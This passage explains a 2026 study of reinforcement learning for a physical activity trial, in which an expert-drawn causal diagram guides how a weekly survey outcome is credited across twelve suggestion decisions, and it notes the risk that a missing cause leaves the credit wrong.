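The case for a better credit model is strongest when results are scarce. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for a health trial with 75 participants. The system decides twice a day, six days a week, whether to send each participant a suggestion to be active. The outcome is a weekly survey of how the person feels about exercise, so 12 decisions share one result. Over 36 weeks, the system makes up to 432 decisions per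 person and gets at most 36 results, some of which will be missing.

With only 36 results per person, uniform credit would have little chance of averaging out the noise. Liu and colleagues instead start with a diagram, drawn by experts, of how a suggestion might affect the weekly outcome. For example, a suggestion may change how many steps the person takes in the next four hours, or how much they expect to enjoy being active. One design they propose uses these measurements to divide the weekly reward among the 12 decisions. The diagram also includes a harmful route, in which too many suggestions become a burden and people stop finding the app useful. If the experts have left out an important cause, the credit may be wrong, and the mistake is unlikely to show up in so few results.
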